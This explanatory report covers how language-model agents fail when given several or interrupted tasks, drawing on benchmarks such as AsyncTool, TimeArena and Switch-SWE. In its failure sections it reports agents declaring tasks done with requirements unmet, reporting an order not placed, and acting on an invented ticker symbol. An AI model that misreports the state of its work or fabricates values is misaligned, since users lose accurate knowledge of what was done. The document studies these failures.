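# Why Language-Model Agents Leave Tasks Unfinished When Handling Several at Once, and Whether Reminders Help

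## What does it mean for an agent to work on several tasks at once?

A language-model agent is a program that uses a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to carry out tasks by taking actions like editing files or sending email. People now give these agents several jobs at once, or interrupt one job with another, and the agents often leave some of the work undone. An agent may finish one job and report success without starting the others, or lose track of its progress on a job that was interrupted. Developers have tried to fix this with to-do lists, timed reminders and separate records for each job, and researchers have built tests to measure how much these help. Most of these problems and remedies stem from how an agent runs.

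### The agent loop

Suppose an office worker gives an agent three errands in one message. The agent has to ask the printer supplier what a toner cartridge costs and order one if it's under $60, enter a folder of forty receipts into an expense report, and, at 4 p.m., email the team the agenda for tomorrow.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, handles a user's message, and other agents work in much the same way. Software assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of tools the model may call and the user's message. The model reads the prompt and produces either a tool call or a message to the user. If it calls the email tool to write to the supplier, the software sends the email, adds the call and its result to the end of the prompt, and runs the model again on the whole prompt. The model might then open the first receipt. The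 cycle repeats until the model writes a message to the user instead of calling a tool.

Nothing in this bare loop compares that last message with the list of errands. If the model writes that it has filed the expense report, the run ends, even if the toner errand isn't done. The model runs only when a tool result or a user's message comes in, so nothing starts it at 4 p.m.

The scaffold, or harness, is the software around the model. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) defines it by what it controls: what the model sees, which tools it may call, where the system stores state and when execution may stop. In *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, a survey of agent design, Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026) treat an agent as a model plus a harness and argue that performance depends on both together. The same model can perform noticeably better or worse in a different scaffold, which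 is why one might expect a reminder to help even though it changes only the scaffold.

The text a model reads at each step is its context. Codex resends the whole conversation with every call, so the model has no record of anything left out of that text. The context grows with every action, but each model has a context window, which is the maximum number of tokens (words or pieces of words) it can read and write in one call. Problems can start well before the window is full. *Context engineering* (He, 2026), a guide for developers who use Anthropic's models, describes "context rot", a decline in how accurately a model recalls information as the context gets longer.

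The usual remedy is compaction, which replaces older parts of the context with a summary. The harness in *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) checks the size of the context after each tool result and compacts it if it exceeds a threshold. In the Anthropic system that He describes, the default threshold is 150,000 tokens. Compaction is, in He's words, "lossy by design". That may be tolerable for an agent with one job, but if an agent with three jobs compacts its context while working on the receipts, the summary could easily be mostly about receipts and leave out details like the $60 limit on the toner.

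He describes two other ways to save room. The scaffold can replace old tool results with a short placeholder and keep a record of the call, since the agent can usually fetch a file again. The agent can also keep external memory by writing notes in a file outside the context and reading them back later. These notes survive compaction, but they contain only what the agent wrote down, and they have no effect until something brings them back into the context.

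### One sequence of actions

An agent with three errands takes one action at a time, and each action belongs to one of the errands. With T for toner, R for receipts and A for the agenda, a run might go T1, R1, R2, R3, T2, R4 and so on, with A1 somewhere near the end. Other things can happen in parallel, such as the supplier typing a reply while the agent enters receipts. But the model still chooses its actions one after another, so multitasking means deciding which errand to work on next and picking it up where it left off. There are experimental exceptions, such as the format described in *Multi-Stream LLMs* (2026), in which a model sends an email, a calendar entry and a support ticket in one pass instead of the three turns an ordinary loop would need.

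When several agents run side by side instead, each has its own context, and often its own copy of the files. Tian, Hu and Du (2026), in *Context as a Resource*, point out that if these agents all run the same model, they differ only in the text in their contexts. Separate contexts do prevent some confusion. In the single shared context they tested, a warning attached to one request ("do not modify business code") could stop the agent from making code changes that another task needed. Separate agents had trouble combining their results. On pairs of tasks that touched the same parts of a program, the agents' code passed 90% of the test cases in their own copies, but about a third after the system merged the copies.

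### Tasks with waiting times

The simplest reason for an agent to switch tasks is that one of them has to wait. *AsyncTool* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests this by giving an agent two or three tasks together, with tools that return their results late. In the paper's worked example, one task needs the calls f1, f3 and f5 in that order, and the other needs f2 and then f4. The agent calls f1 and learns that the result isn't ready. It can't sensibly call f3 yet, because f3 depends on f1, but it can call f2. When f1's result arrives, the agent should go back to the first task.

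*TIMEARENA* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) is an early simulation of multitasking in which even GPT-4 fell well short of the best possible times. A household example from it shows how much time multitasking can save. The agent has to make tea and wash clothes. For the tea, it washes a teapot (4 minutes) and a cup (5), boils water (8), makes the tea (3) and pours it (2). For the clothes, it runs the washing machine (20) and hangs up the washing (5). Done one after another, these steps take 46 minutes according to the paper, although the durations it lists add up to 47.

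Boiling water and running the machine don't occupy the agent, however. If it starts both at once, treating the starts as instantaneous, the schedule can go like this:

| Minutes | What the agent does | What runs unattended |
|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | Washes the teapot | Washing machine, water heating |
| 4–9 | Washes the cup | Washing machine; water boils at minute 8 |
| 9–12 | Makes the tea | Washing machine |
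| 12–14 | Pours the tea | Washing machine |
| 14–20 | Waits | Washing machine |
| 20–25 | Hangs up the clothes | Nothing |

That comes to 25 minutes, since the tea can be made while the machine runs. No schedule can be shorter, because the clothes need 20 minutes in the machine and 5 on the line.

Switching between tasks can help or hurt, depending on when the agent switches and whether it comes back. An agent that overlaps the steps of the tea perfectly but starts the washing machine only after pouring needs 14 minutes for the tea and another 25 for the laundry, or 39 in all. An agent that starts the machine first but never returns to it finishes the tea at minute 14 and leaves the wet clothes in the drum. Waiting is sometimes acceptable too. An agent that starts the machine first has nothing else to do between minutes 14 and 20, and Zhang and colleagues count such a wait as necessary. Waiting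 for the water to boil while the cup is still dirty would be unnecessary.

The example makes switching look too easy in one respect. A washing machine keeps track of its place in the cycle while you do something else, but if you leave an expense report half-finished, you have to keep track of where you stopped.

### Interruption and return

Sometimes the agent has no say in when it leaves a task. The office worker might break in at receipt 17 with an urgent request, then another, and an hour later ask for the rest of the receipts. Chang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Switch-SWE*, study this with programming tasks that arrive in stages. If task A has three stages, the uninterrupted session is

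A1, A2, A3, submit A

and an interrupted session might be

A1, B1, C1, D1, E1, A2, B2, C2, D2, E2, A3, submit A

where B to E are other unfinished tasks from the same software project. Delete everything that belongs to B, C, D and E from the longer line and the shorter one is left, with the same requests in the same order. The same hidden tests grade task A in both sessions. If agents do systematically worse in the interrupted session, the intervening work is the natural suspect.

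When the agent returns to task A, it has to recover the task state: what the task requires, what it has already done, what remains, and what it is waiting for. It doesn't have to remember that the task exists, since each request names the folder to work in. Chang and colleagues keep a separate folder for each task, so the half-written code is still there when the agent comes back to it. But the folder holds only code. The requirement from stage A1 and the reason for an odd-looking edit are further back in the conversation, followed by everything that came afterwards.

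This kind of interruption saves no time, unlike switching from the kettle to the teapot. Researchers can therefore use it to isolate how much leaving a task and returning to it hurts performance.

### Acting later, at a cue or a time

The agenda email poses a different problem because it requires no action until 4 p.m., when the agent will be busy with receipts.

Psychologists call the human version of this ability prospective memory, which means remembering to carry out an intention later, usually in the middle of something else. Fakour Manavi, Loprinzi and Smith (2026), in *Temporal dynamics*, describe the two standard kinds. In event-based prospective memory, the cue is something in the surroundings, as when seeing the library reminds someone to return a book. In time-based prospective memory, the cue is a time or a delay, as when someone has to ring a friend at 3 p.m., and people check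 the clock now and then, more often as the time gets close. Both kinds require remembering *that* something is due as well as *what* it is, and a person who remembers what the task is may still not remember that it is due. Loft, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Poorer event-based compared to time-based prospective memory*, had 79 people add up household bills while keeping track of chores in other rooms, one of which was to empty a washing machine when its light turned purple. The participants picked out the right chore almost 90% of the time in a multiple-choice test afterwards, but they had carried out only 65% of the event-based chores and 77% of the time-based ones at the right moment. Event-based tasks are usually easier, and the same people did better on them (95%, against 78% for time-based tasks) in a standard test where an examiner put the cue in front of them, whereas in the house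 they had to remember to go and look for it.

An agent waiting for an email it hasn't opened is in a similar position. *PM-Bench* (Liu and Gabriel, 2026), this report's main evidence on reminders, turns a psychological test of this type into a simulated week for agents. At each of 80 steps, the agent picks an everyday activity to carry on with and decides which deferred tasks, if any, to do. Some tasks depend on the time, such as "Take asthma medication at 21:00", and others depend on an event, such as booking an appointment when a slot opens. The agent sees the clock and the inbox only when it checks them. *PM-Bench* defines the due set at a given step as the tasks that are still valid and whose condition holds at that step. An agent can miss a task in the set or act on one outside it. The second error, called a false alarm, includes acting on a task that the user has cancelled or that the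 agent has already done.

### The ways it goes wrong

*Task neglect* is failing to start, continue or return to an assigned task, such as when the supplier's price arrives and the agent never looks at it. An agent *declares a task done too early* when it reports completion with requirements still unmet, such as when it has entered only 31 of the 40 receipts. Because a message to the user ends the loop, this mistake usually goes uncorrected unless a person or the scaffold catches it.

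*Losing task state* is harder to spot because the agent does resume the task. It might enter the first dozen receipts a second time, or forget that the user wanted taxis listed separately. *Mixing up tasks* means carrying material from one task into another, such as applying the $60 toner limit to the expense claims. Shi and colleagues give the example of an agent that calls a flight-booking tool when it should be continuing with data processing.

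An agent makes a *needless switch* when it leaves a task it could have advanced and works on another, with no gain in time or value. *Needless waiting* is idling while another task has a step ready. A scaffold that strongly discourages one may well cause more of the other. Counting switches won't show whether it has balanced the two, because Shi and colleagues found frequent switchers among both their weak and strong models. An agent can also err without waiting or switching if it continues a task before the result it depends on has arrived, sometimes using an invented value instead.

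Several of these failures can look the same in a completion score. If the agent didn't order the toner, it may have never begun the errand, lost it in a compaction, or reported an order it didn't place. Chang and colleagues score only the final code for the interrupted task, then look for causes in the logs of what the agents did. Liu and Gabriel count misses, late completions and false alarms separately, so readers can see whether an agent that catches more due tasks is simply acting more often.

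## What goes wrong when an agent is given several tasks together?

The tea-and-laundry example comes from a simulation that Zhang and colleagues used in an early study of how agents perform as the number of tasks grows. They wrote 30 tasks for it, ten each in cooking, housework and laboratory work, and gave agents one, two or three at a time.

### From one task to three

Each action in TimeArena takes between 1 and 10 minutes and ties up the objects it uses, so an agent can't cook soup in a pot that's already being used to boil water. The simulator displays how long an action will take only after the agent starts it, so until then the agent has to guess. A run ends when the agent finishes every task, uses up its time (40 minutes per task), or takes five incorrect actions in a row.

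Zhang and colleagues used four measures. The progress score is the share of the required work that the agent did, with longer actions counting for more. Completion speed is that score divided by the minutes the agent took to reach it. The completion rate is the percentage of task sets in which the agent finished every task, so cooking two dishes out of three counts the same as cooking none. The average completion time covers only the finished sets.

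These are the completion rates for cooking:

| Model | One task | Two tasks | Three tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 90% | 70% | 40% |
| GPT-3.5 | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini Pro | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Vicuna-13B (open-weight) | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| OpenChat-3.5 (open-weight) | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| Mistral-7B (open-weight) | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| Mixtral-8x7B (open-weight) | 10% | 0% | 0% |

GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro, and every open-weight model fell to zero, so the main divide in 2024 was between GPT-4 and the other models. Cooking was also the hardest setting. GPT-4 still finished 90% of the three-task sets in housework and 60% in the laboratory. Each percentage is based on only ten task sets, so one set changes it by ten percentage points.

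GPT-4 and Vicuna-13B failed in different ways, as their progress scores show. With three dishes to cook, GPT-4 did 82.5% of the work, so its 40% completion rate mostly reflects small amounts of work left undone. Vicuna-13B did 84.6% of the work with one dish but only 26.0% with three. Three dishes are roughly three times the work, so Vicuna did about as much cooking in total as it did with one dish, despite having three times as long.

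The weaker models often stopped making progress partway through a run and stayed stuck until time ran out. Zhang and colleagues read the logs and found the agents alternating between an incorrect action and a wait. A wait counts as a valid action, so the rule that ends a run after five errors in a row never applied. When the researchers had the agents explain each step, the agents often wrote that waiting could pause the incorrect action, but then failed to correct it.

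GPT-4 seems to have rarely overlapped tasks, which is a different weakness. Zhang and colleagues tested this by cutting the kitchen down to one pot, one fryer and one oven. An agent that had been using several pots at once should have slowed down, but GPT-4's average time for a pair of dishes barely changed (52.6 minutes before and 51.6 after). This evidence is suggestive at best, because the averages cover only the pairs GPT-4 finished, seven before the change and five after.

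Writing a plan first did not help GPT-4 finish sets of cooking or laboratory tasks. Zhang and colleagues had it list the actions, work out which depended on which, estimate how long each would take, and plan to start the longest hands-free actions first. The researchers used much the same greedy rule to calculate the best possible times, so the rule itself was sound. But GPT-4 finished only 10% of the cooking pairs with a plan, against 70% without one, and none of the three-dish sets, against 40%. In the laboratory, it finished the same share of two-task and three-task sets with or without a plan.

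Zhang and colleagues suggest three reasons. GPT-4 had trouble identifying the actions and their dependencies, its estimates of durations added more errors to the schedule, and it then kept to the flawed plan during the simulation. The researchers had applied the rule to the true durations, whereas GPT-4 had to choose an order before those durations were available.

With a lighter prompt, GPT-4 was told to think before each action and to try not to wait if it could do something else. Its average time on three household tasks fell from 54.8 minutes to 46.5, but it failed one more of the ten sets. In cooking, it finished none of the three-dish sets. Discouraging waiting can apparently lead a model to finish fewer tasks, at least if the model is as old as GPT-4.

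### Tools with delayed results

Shi and colleagues replaced the simulated kitchen with software tools. They took tasks from two existing tests of tool use, had Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite each one so that it required a fixed sequence of calls, and corrected the results by hand. This left 358 tasks in 12 categories, from file systems to stock trading. They combined these into 712 sets, 252 with two tasks and 460 with three. About half of the sets mix categories.

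The agent makes one call per turn and labels it with the task it belongs to. Its instructions state outright that it can switch to another task while a call is pending, so it doesn't have to discover this. In the paper's worked example, one task is to find the ticker symbol of a company called Alpha Tech, check the share price and buy 20 shares at $1,320.50. The other is to create a folder named "Projects" inside the "workspace" folder. A correct run goes like this:

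1. The agent looks up Alpha Tech's ticker symbol. The call is still running, so it gets no result.
2. It switches to the second task and opens the workspace folder. The ticker symbol, ALPH, now arrives.
3. It goes back to the first task and looks up the price of ALPH. Confirmation arrives that the workspace folder is open.
4. It creates the Projects folder. The price arrives, $1,320.45.
5. It orders 20 shares of ALPH at $1,320.50.

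Every result arrives one turn late, after the agent has started something else. The agent then has to match the result to the right task and remember why that task needed it.

Shi and colleagues score the runs at three levels. At the step level, they compare the agent's functions and arguments with the correct ones using F1, a score that penalises both wrong calls and missing ones. At the sub-task level, an agent gets credit for one of its tasks if it made all the required calls and left the files, accounts and so on in the right state. Despite its name, the task level covers the whole set of tasks, and the overall score is the percentage of sets in which the agent got every task right. An agent can make extra calls without losing credit in the sequence checks, which cover only the required calls.

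The same model can score very differently at the three levels. Kimi-K2 scored 96.1 for choosing functions, completed 56.8% of the individual tasks, and got everything right in only 24.4% of the sets. GPT-4.1, the best of the 19 models, scored 38.06 overall. The table shows some of the others, with the results for pairs and trios calculated from the paper's breakdown by category.

| Model | Individual tasks completed | Sets of two | Sets of three | Overall |
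|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 67.1% | 48.8% | 32.2% | 38.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.1% | 42.1% | 27.2% | 32.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (open-weight) | 56.2% | 34.1% | 26.1% | 28.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B (open-weight) | 56.5% | 32.9% | 20.4% | 24.9% |
| Qwen3-8B (open-weight) | 29.3% | 20.6% | 5.2% | 10.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B (open-weight) | 20.5% | 9.1% | 3.3% | 5.3% |
| Llama-3.1-70B (open-weight) | 17.8% | 6.0% | 1.1% | 2.8% |

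The paper's text gives different figures for the effect of a third task, with Gemini 2.5 Pro falling from 42.56 to 32.44 and Qwen3-8B from 27.91 to 10.67. But 32.44 and 10.67 are the models' overall scores, which combine results on two and three tasks, so the text understates how badly they did on three.

### How much of the drop is arithmetic

An agent can be less likely to finish all its tasks when given three instead of two, even if the third doesn't interfere with the others. If it independently completes each task with probability *p*, however many it is given, it completes both of two tasks with probability *p*² and all of three with probability *p*³.

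Gemini 2.5 Pro's success rates of 42.1% on pairs of tasks and 27.2% on trios both imply a success rate of about 65% per task (the square root of the first and the cube root of the second). This suggests, roughly, that a third task didn't make the other two any harder for Gemini. The same calculation gives GPT-4.1 70% per task in pairs and 69% in trios, while Qwen3-8B declines from 45% to 37%. The calculation assumes that the tasks are equally hard and that failures are unrelated. Neither assumption is quite true, but it's hard to see how that alone would produce such a close match between pairs and trios for Gemini and GPT-4.1.

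Shi and colleagues also tested four open-weight models on two, three and four tasks with immediate results, and describe the difficulty as growing nonlinearly. Qwen2.5-72B completed every task in 50.8%, 33.7% and 22.0% of the sets. If tasks succeed independently, those rates imply per-task success of 71%, 70% and 68%. Llama-3.3-70B completed 20.6%, 8.7% and 3.7% of the sets, or about 45%, 44% and 44% per task. For both models, nearly all of the decline comes from having more tasks to complete, since the per-task rate barely changes.

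Delayed results, however, lowered scores substantially. On the same 252 pairs, Llama-3.3-70B fell from 20.6% with immediate results to 9.1% with delayed ones, and GLM-4-9B fell from 21.4% to 10.3%. Delaying every result by two turns lowered most scores further, with DeepSeek-V3.1 dropping from 28.9% of all sets to 14.6%. Qwen-Max unexpectedly improved from 25.6% to 30.8%, so differences of around five points probably don't mean much.

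The overall score is still useful, because someone who hands over three errands wants all three done. But an agent that completes each task 65% of the time will complete all three only about a quarter of the time, even if the tasks don't affect each other, so a low overall score is weak evidence of interference. TimeArena offers slightly better evidence. GPT-4 scored 90% on single cooking tasks, which would imply about 73% on sets of three, but it scored 40%. That gap could easily come from limited pots and time, and there were only ten sets.

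### Neglect, haste and confusion

The simplest failure in AsyncTool is that the agent leaves a task out. Shi and colleagues report that some models start with the last task in the prompt and neglect the earlier ones. They saw this more often with three tasks than with two, and more often in small models. In their printed example, however, the agent neglects the last task. It has to compare and rename some files, turn a list of numbers into text, and comment on a social media post. It alternates between the first two tasks and never makes a call for the third. There may be more than one pattern of neglect, but the paper describes the failures without counting them.

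Other agents act before they have the result they need. In the shares example, a failing agent looks up Alpha Tech's ticker symbol but, before the lookup finishes, requests the price of "ATGL", a symbol it made up. The correct symbol arrives one turn later. Shi and colleagues consider such premature calls the main weakness of the low-scoring models. The better models delayed the second call because it depended on the first, and worked on something else in the meantime.

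The third type of failure is using a tool that belongs to another task. In the paper's example, the agent looks up the ticker symbol and then opens the workspace folder, as in the correct run, but labels the second call as part of the share purchase. It seems to have known what to do but lost track of which task the step was for. Shi and colleagues report that models rarely recovered from this kind of confusion and that one mix-up tended to lead to more.

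Agents can fail even when they don't neglect any of their tasks. Shi and colleagues write that neglect was almost absent in models with around 70 billion parameters, yet Llama-3.1-70B and Llama-3.3-70B had overall scores of only 2.81 and 5.34. The step-level results help explain this. Llama-3.1-70B scored 89.6 for choosing functions but 47.1 for filling in their arguments, so it probably started its tasks and picked sensible tools, but gave them the wrong inputs. It isn't clear that a to-do list or a reminder would fix that.

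An example might help, though. When Shi and colleagues added one successful run to the prompt, Llama-3.1-8B's overall score rose from 1.26 to 6.74, and its score for arguments rose from 43.7 to 63.4. Most of the other small models gained less. The researchers didn't try this with the 70B Llama models, so it's unclear how much of those models' trouble came from not knowing what a correct call should look like.

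Larger models scored higher within each family. Qwen2.5 scored 6.0 with 7 billion parameters, 18.8 with 14 billion, 24.9 with 32 billion and 31.0 with 72 billion. But family mattered more than size, since the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 beat both 70-billion-parameter Llamas.

### Why frequent switching proves little

To measure how well agents use their waiting time, Shi and colleagues count the most consecutive turns an agent spends on one task, which they call the same-task streak, and average this over all the sets. The correct run above alternates between shares and folders on every turn, so its streak is 1. An agent that made all three calls for the shares before starting on the folder would have a streak of 3.

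A low streak is desirable when results are slow. GPT-4.1 had a fairly low one, but so did some of the small open-weight models that did badly. An agent can alternate perfectly between two tasks while passing the wrong arguments to both, or it can make a single call for each task, declare everything finished, and end up with a streak of 1. The streak measures only how an agent divided its turns, so it doesn't show whether the agent remembered what each task was waiting for.

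Long streaks on one task aren't always bad either. DeepSeek-V3.1 stayed on the same task for longer than the closed models did and still came close to them in overall score. If one task has many more steps than the others, the agent may have to do its last few steps in a row because the other tasks are already finished.

### The cost of earlier tasks

People often give an agent a new request after it has finished the last one. *C³-Bench* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tests models on sequences of up to four related requests and estimates that each additional task lowers the tested models' accuracy by 10.1% on average.

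That number needs careful interpretation because the agents never had two open tasks at once. Yu and colleagues supplied a correct history of the earlier requests and scored only the last one, so mistakes on early requests couldn't affect later ones. They also wrote each later request to omit a detail that the agent has to find in the conversation. For instance, a user might ask about the weather in New York and then about "traffic conditions" without repeating the city.

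GPT-4.1 got 69.1% right with no earlier tasks, 47.7% with one, 41.0% with two and 35.9% with three. The first earlier task lowered its score by about 21 points, the second by 7 and the third by 5. The first drop is probably so large because the context now contains an earlier task and the request is also no longer complete in itself.

In a second version of the test, the history included the tool calls and results from the earlier tasks as well as the requests and final answers. GPT-4.1 did better than in the first version despite the longer context, scoring 58.2% after one earlier task and 42.6% after three. At least part of the drop in performance in the first version therefore came from missing information, and the amount of text mattered less. A scaffold that hides finished work to save room could be making the next request harder.

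Performance on single tasks was also a poor predictor of performance on a sequence of tasks. xLAM-2-32b, a model specialised for tool use, scored higher than GPT-4.1 when there were no earlier tasks (72.7% against 69.1%) but lower after three earlier tasks (32.0% against 35.9%).

### Whether newer models still have these problems

The models in all three tests are now out of date. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) lists a GPT-6 model in November 2026, while the experiments used GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5. Google (2026) released models in the Gemini 3.8 series in September, and the experiments used Gemini 2.5 Pro. DeepSeek-V3.1, Kimi-K2 and GLM-4 also have successors. The exact scores above are therefore mostly of historical interest, but newer models might still fail in the same ways.

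*AOS-Bench* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested several of the successors in October 2026. It gave each agent a set of computing jobs, first one at a time and then as a stream of requests arriving on a single shared machine. It reports the average success per task, so compounding doesn't lower its scores as it lowers AsyncTool's overall scores.

All five agents did worse when given 20 tasks together than when given one at a time. Claude Opus 5 lost the least, going from 75.5% to 62.5%, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro lost the most, going from 58.1% to 35.4%. With 10 tasks, the losses ranged from 1.8 points for Claude Opus 5, which could be chance, to 25.1 points for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The conditions also differed in time and memory, since the shared runs had a four-hour limit for all 20 tasks and the agents had to divide up the machine's memory. Some of the loss surely came from running out of time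 or memory.

Little of the loss on 20 tasks came from bad work. Tasks that the agents completed normally accounted for at most 1.3 points of it. Most of the rest came from tasks that an agent never took on, hadn't finished when time ran out, or finished only after the machine had exceeded its memory allowance. DeepSeek-V4-Pro never took on 48% of the tasks and GLM-5.3 never took on 25%, while Claude Opus 5 took on every one.

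Zhu and colleagues then gave each agent the same set of 30 tasks three times. DeepSeek-V4-Pro marked 5 of its 90 tasks as complete and GLM-5.3 marked 11, although each had solved 63.6% of the same tasks when given them individually. Both worked on one task at a time until the six-hour limit and never started most of the others. This is task neglect, but not necessarily forgetting, since the agents could look up the list of waiting tasks at any time. Kimi-K3 completed all 30 tasks in its first and third runs but only 6 in its second, when it also worked on one task at a time. Nothing had changed between the runs, so a developer who tested it only once could have seen either result.

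Late results still cause trouble. In *Async-RBench*, Zeng, Ou and colleagues (2026) had nine agents, including ones based on Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6, hand out parts of a task to helper agents while they kept working. The main agents succeeded 26.0% of the time when the helpers' results came in one by one, and 29.7% when all the results came together at the end. The gap is small, but all nine agents did worse when the results came one by one. Each run had only one overall task, so this isn't a full test of multitasking. Even so, the logs show similar failures. Some main agents ended the run before including a required piece of work, and others acted on an assumption before checking the evidence, much like the agent that invented a ticker symbol.

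## What is lost when an agent returns to an unfinished task?

When an agent never starts a task, the omission is obvious. It's less obvious why an agent would fail at a task it started, left for something else and came back to, since its half-finished work is in front of it. Chang and colleagues measured how often this happens by giving coding agents each task twice, once without interruption and once with four other unfinished tasks mixed in.

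### The same task in two sessions

Chang and colleagues' benchmark contains 200 tasks from 19 public Python projects, each based on a real repair by the project's developers. The original bug report or proposal becomes the first request, and comments that reviewers made before accepting the repair become the later ones. The researchers also wrote some requirements themselves where they wanted the tests to cover more. The requests accumulate, so the agent must still satisfy the first while working on the third.

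One task comes from Click, a library for writing command-line programs. It concerns flags, which are options that a user turns on by typing something like `--no-colour`. A programmer can give a flag a default value, but a default of True is ambiguous. It can mean the plain value True, or it can mean "act as if the user had typed the flag". Laid over the paper's sample schedule, the two sessions would look like this:

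| Uninterrupted session | Switched session |
|---|---|
| Click 1: settle what a default of True means | Click 1 |
| | First requests for tasks B, C, D and E |
| Click 2: extend the rule to defaults that a function computes | Click 2 |
| | Second requests for B, C, D and E |
| Click 3: handle some awkward cases | Click 3 |
| Submit the Click task | Submit the Click task |

Tasks B to E are also repairs to Click. The actual schedules are longer than this one. The median switched session has 22 requests, moves between folders 15 times and returns to the main task three times.

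Each task is done both with and without interruption because coding tasks vary widely in difficulty. If one group of agents did easy tasks without interruption and another did hard tasks with it, the difficulty could explain any difference in results. The two sessions for each task have the same requests, tests and time limit of 15 minutes per request, and both start with clean files and an empty conversation. The tasks also have separate folders, so the difference between the sessions is the other work and the conversation it leaves behind.

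The comparison is still uncertain because Chang and colleagues ran each task only once per condition, and agents rarely do exactly the same thing twice. They also chose the tasks partly on the outcomes of earlier runs, which could have made the measured effect larger or smaller than it would be on a random selection. Finally, they allowed at most three continuations after a timeout per session, and a switched session has to spread those over many more requests.

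### How much agents lose

The resumption gap is the success rate in uninterrupted sessions minus the success rate in switched ones. Chang and colleagues tested seven configurations, each pairing a model with a scaffold, and all seven succeeded less often in switched sessions. With 200 tasks, a gap of one percentage point is a difference of two tasks.

| Model and scaffold | Uninterrupted | Switched | Gap | Gap, near interruptions | Gap, far interruptions |
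|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode | 46.5% | 31.5% | 15.0 | 11.0 | 19.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex | 52.5% | 38.0% | 14.5 | 13.0 | 16.0 |
| Kimi K3, KimiCode | 48.0% | 34.5% | 13.5 | 12.0 | 15.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, Codex | 41.0% | 28.0% | 13.0 | 10.0 | 16.0 |
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 53.5% | 41.5% | 12.0 | 8.0 | 16.0 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, Gemini CLI | 29.5% | 23.0% | 6.5 | 2.0 | 11.0 |
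| GLM-5.3, OpenCode | 49.0% | 43.0% | 6.0 | 1.0 | 11.0 |

The average gap is 11.5 points, or 23 tasks out of 200. Chance could explain part of the smallest gaps, which are 12 or 13 tasks, but it's unlikely to explain why the gaps are in the same direction for all seven configurations. The largest and smallest gaps both belong to open-weight models.

A small gap in points doesn't always mean that an agent loses little, because it may have had fewer successes to lose. Gemini 3.7 Flash lost only 6.5 points, but that was 22% of its successes, the same proportion as for Claude Opus 5. GLM-5.3 lost 12%, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash lost almost a third.

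Switching also changed the ranking. Claude Opus 5 came first in uninterrupted sessions and GLM-5.3 came first in switched ones, but GLM-5.3 led by only three tasks, so a rerun could easily reverse that result. The contrast between GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 is more convincing. They were one point apart without interruptions and 8.5 points apart with them, so an ordinary coding benchmark would have shown almost no difference between the two.

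The last two columns of the table compare two kinds of interruption. Chang and colleagues call two tasks near if the developers' repairs changed different files in at least one shared folder, and far if the repairs had no folder in common. They gave half of the main tasks four near interruptions and the other half four far ones. The gap averaged 8.1 points for near interruptions and 14.9 for far ones, and it was larger for far interruptions in every configuration.

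It would be natural to expect the opposite, since tasks in neighbouring files should be easier to mix up.

 

Chang and colleagues suggest that nearby work may give the agent reusable knowledge of the code, but they don't claim to have shown this. The near and far groups contain different tasks, so they could also differ in some other way. The far tasks weren't simply harder, because five of the seven configurations did better on them than on the near tasks when they weren't interrupted.

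### What returning costs

According to the paper's text, a whole switched session uses 4.5 to 11.1 times as many tokens as an uninterrupted one, though its table gives a range from 3.1 times for GLM-5.3 to 11.9 times for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Most of the extra tokens come from including work on five tasks, which would use more tokens than one task even without interruptions.

The count is also cumulative, so a page of text from task B counts again at each step the agent takes on task A while that page is still in its context.

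A more useful figure counts only the tokens used in the resumed stages, which are the requests for the main task that come after other work. It excludes the four other tasks, the first request and the submission. The resumed stages alone used 1.41 to 2.95 times as many tokens as the entire uninterrupted session. Claude Opus 5, for example, used 5.3 million tokens on them, compared with 3.1 million for the whole task without interruptions. It made only slightly more calls (73 compared with 65), but the average call grew from about 48,000 tokens to about 73,000.

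The history of the other tasks probably accounts for much of that growth, although Chang and colleagues point out that the totals can't separate its effect from those of longer outputs or differences in compaction. Opus also needed more calls for part of the task than it had needed for all of it, which may mean that it spent some of them working out where it had left off.

GLM-5.3's resumed stages used 12.5 of the 15.0 million tokens in the session, which leaves only about 2.5 million for everything else, including all four other tasks. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash used over 76 million on the same things. The benchmark grades only the main task, so an agent that did little work on the others would lose no points and would have less clutter in its context when it returned to the main task. That might explain some of GLM-5.3's small gap. The figure could also be a mistake, since it doesn't fit the range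 in the text.

Leaving out Kimi K3, the larger the factor by which a configuration's token use grew, the larger its gap. This may reflect a wider pattern, but with so few configurations it could be a coincidence, and it wouldn't show which caused which.

### A missed requirement and a muddled submission

Chang and colleagues describe two recurrent errors in the logs. In the first, which they call requirement-state loss, the agent returns to a task and violates or overlooks something it should already have settled. In the second, cross-task interference, material from another task gets into the current one.

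Their example of the first error is the Click task, with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash as the agent. Suppose a program prints in colour by default and has a `--no-colour` flag that sets colour to False. The default of True should mean that colour is on. If Click instead takes True to mean "act as if the user had typed the flag", it turns colour off for everyone.

In the uninterrupted session, the agent added a check that prevents this, then sent computed defaults through the same check. Its code passed every test. In the switched session, the agent decided at the start that the existing code already satisfied the first request. When it returned for the second, it added the check only for computed defaults and left plain defaults unprotected. This code passed the agent's own tests and all 732 hidden tests of existing behaviour, but only three of the seven hidden tests of new behaviour.

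This is weaker evidence of forgetting than it first appears, because the agent made its original misjudgement before any other task had come up and could have made the same one in an uninterrupted session. While handling the later request, the agent edited the lines right next to the gap but still didn't notice it.

The second error appears in a task from Moto, a library that imitates Amazon's cloud services so that programmers can test their software without using the real ones. GPT-5.6 Sol had to fix how notifications reach a message queue. After working on four other tasks, it returned to the right folder and made the intended fix. But when it was asked to submit, it started inspecting the changes in all five folders and never produced a patch that the graders could apply. Without interruptions, the model had passed all 13 tests.

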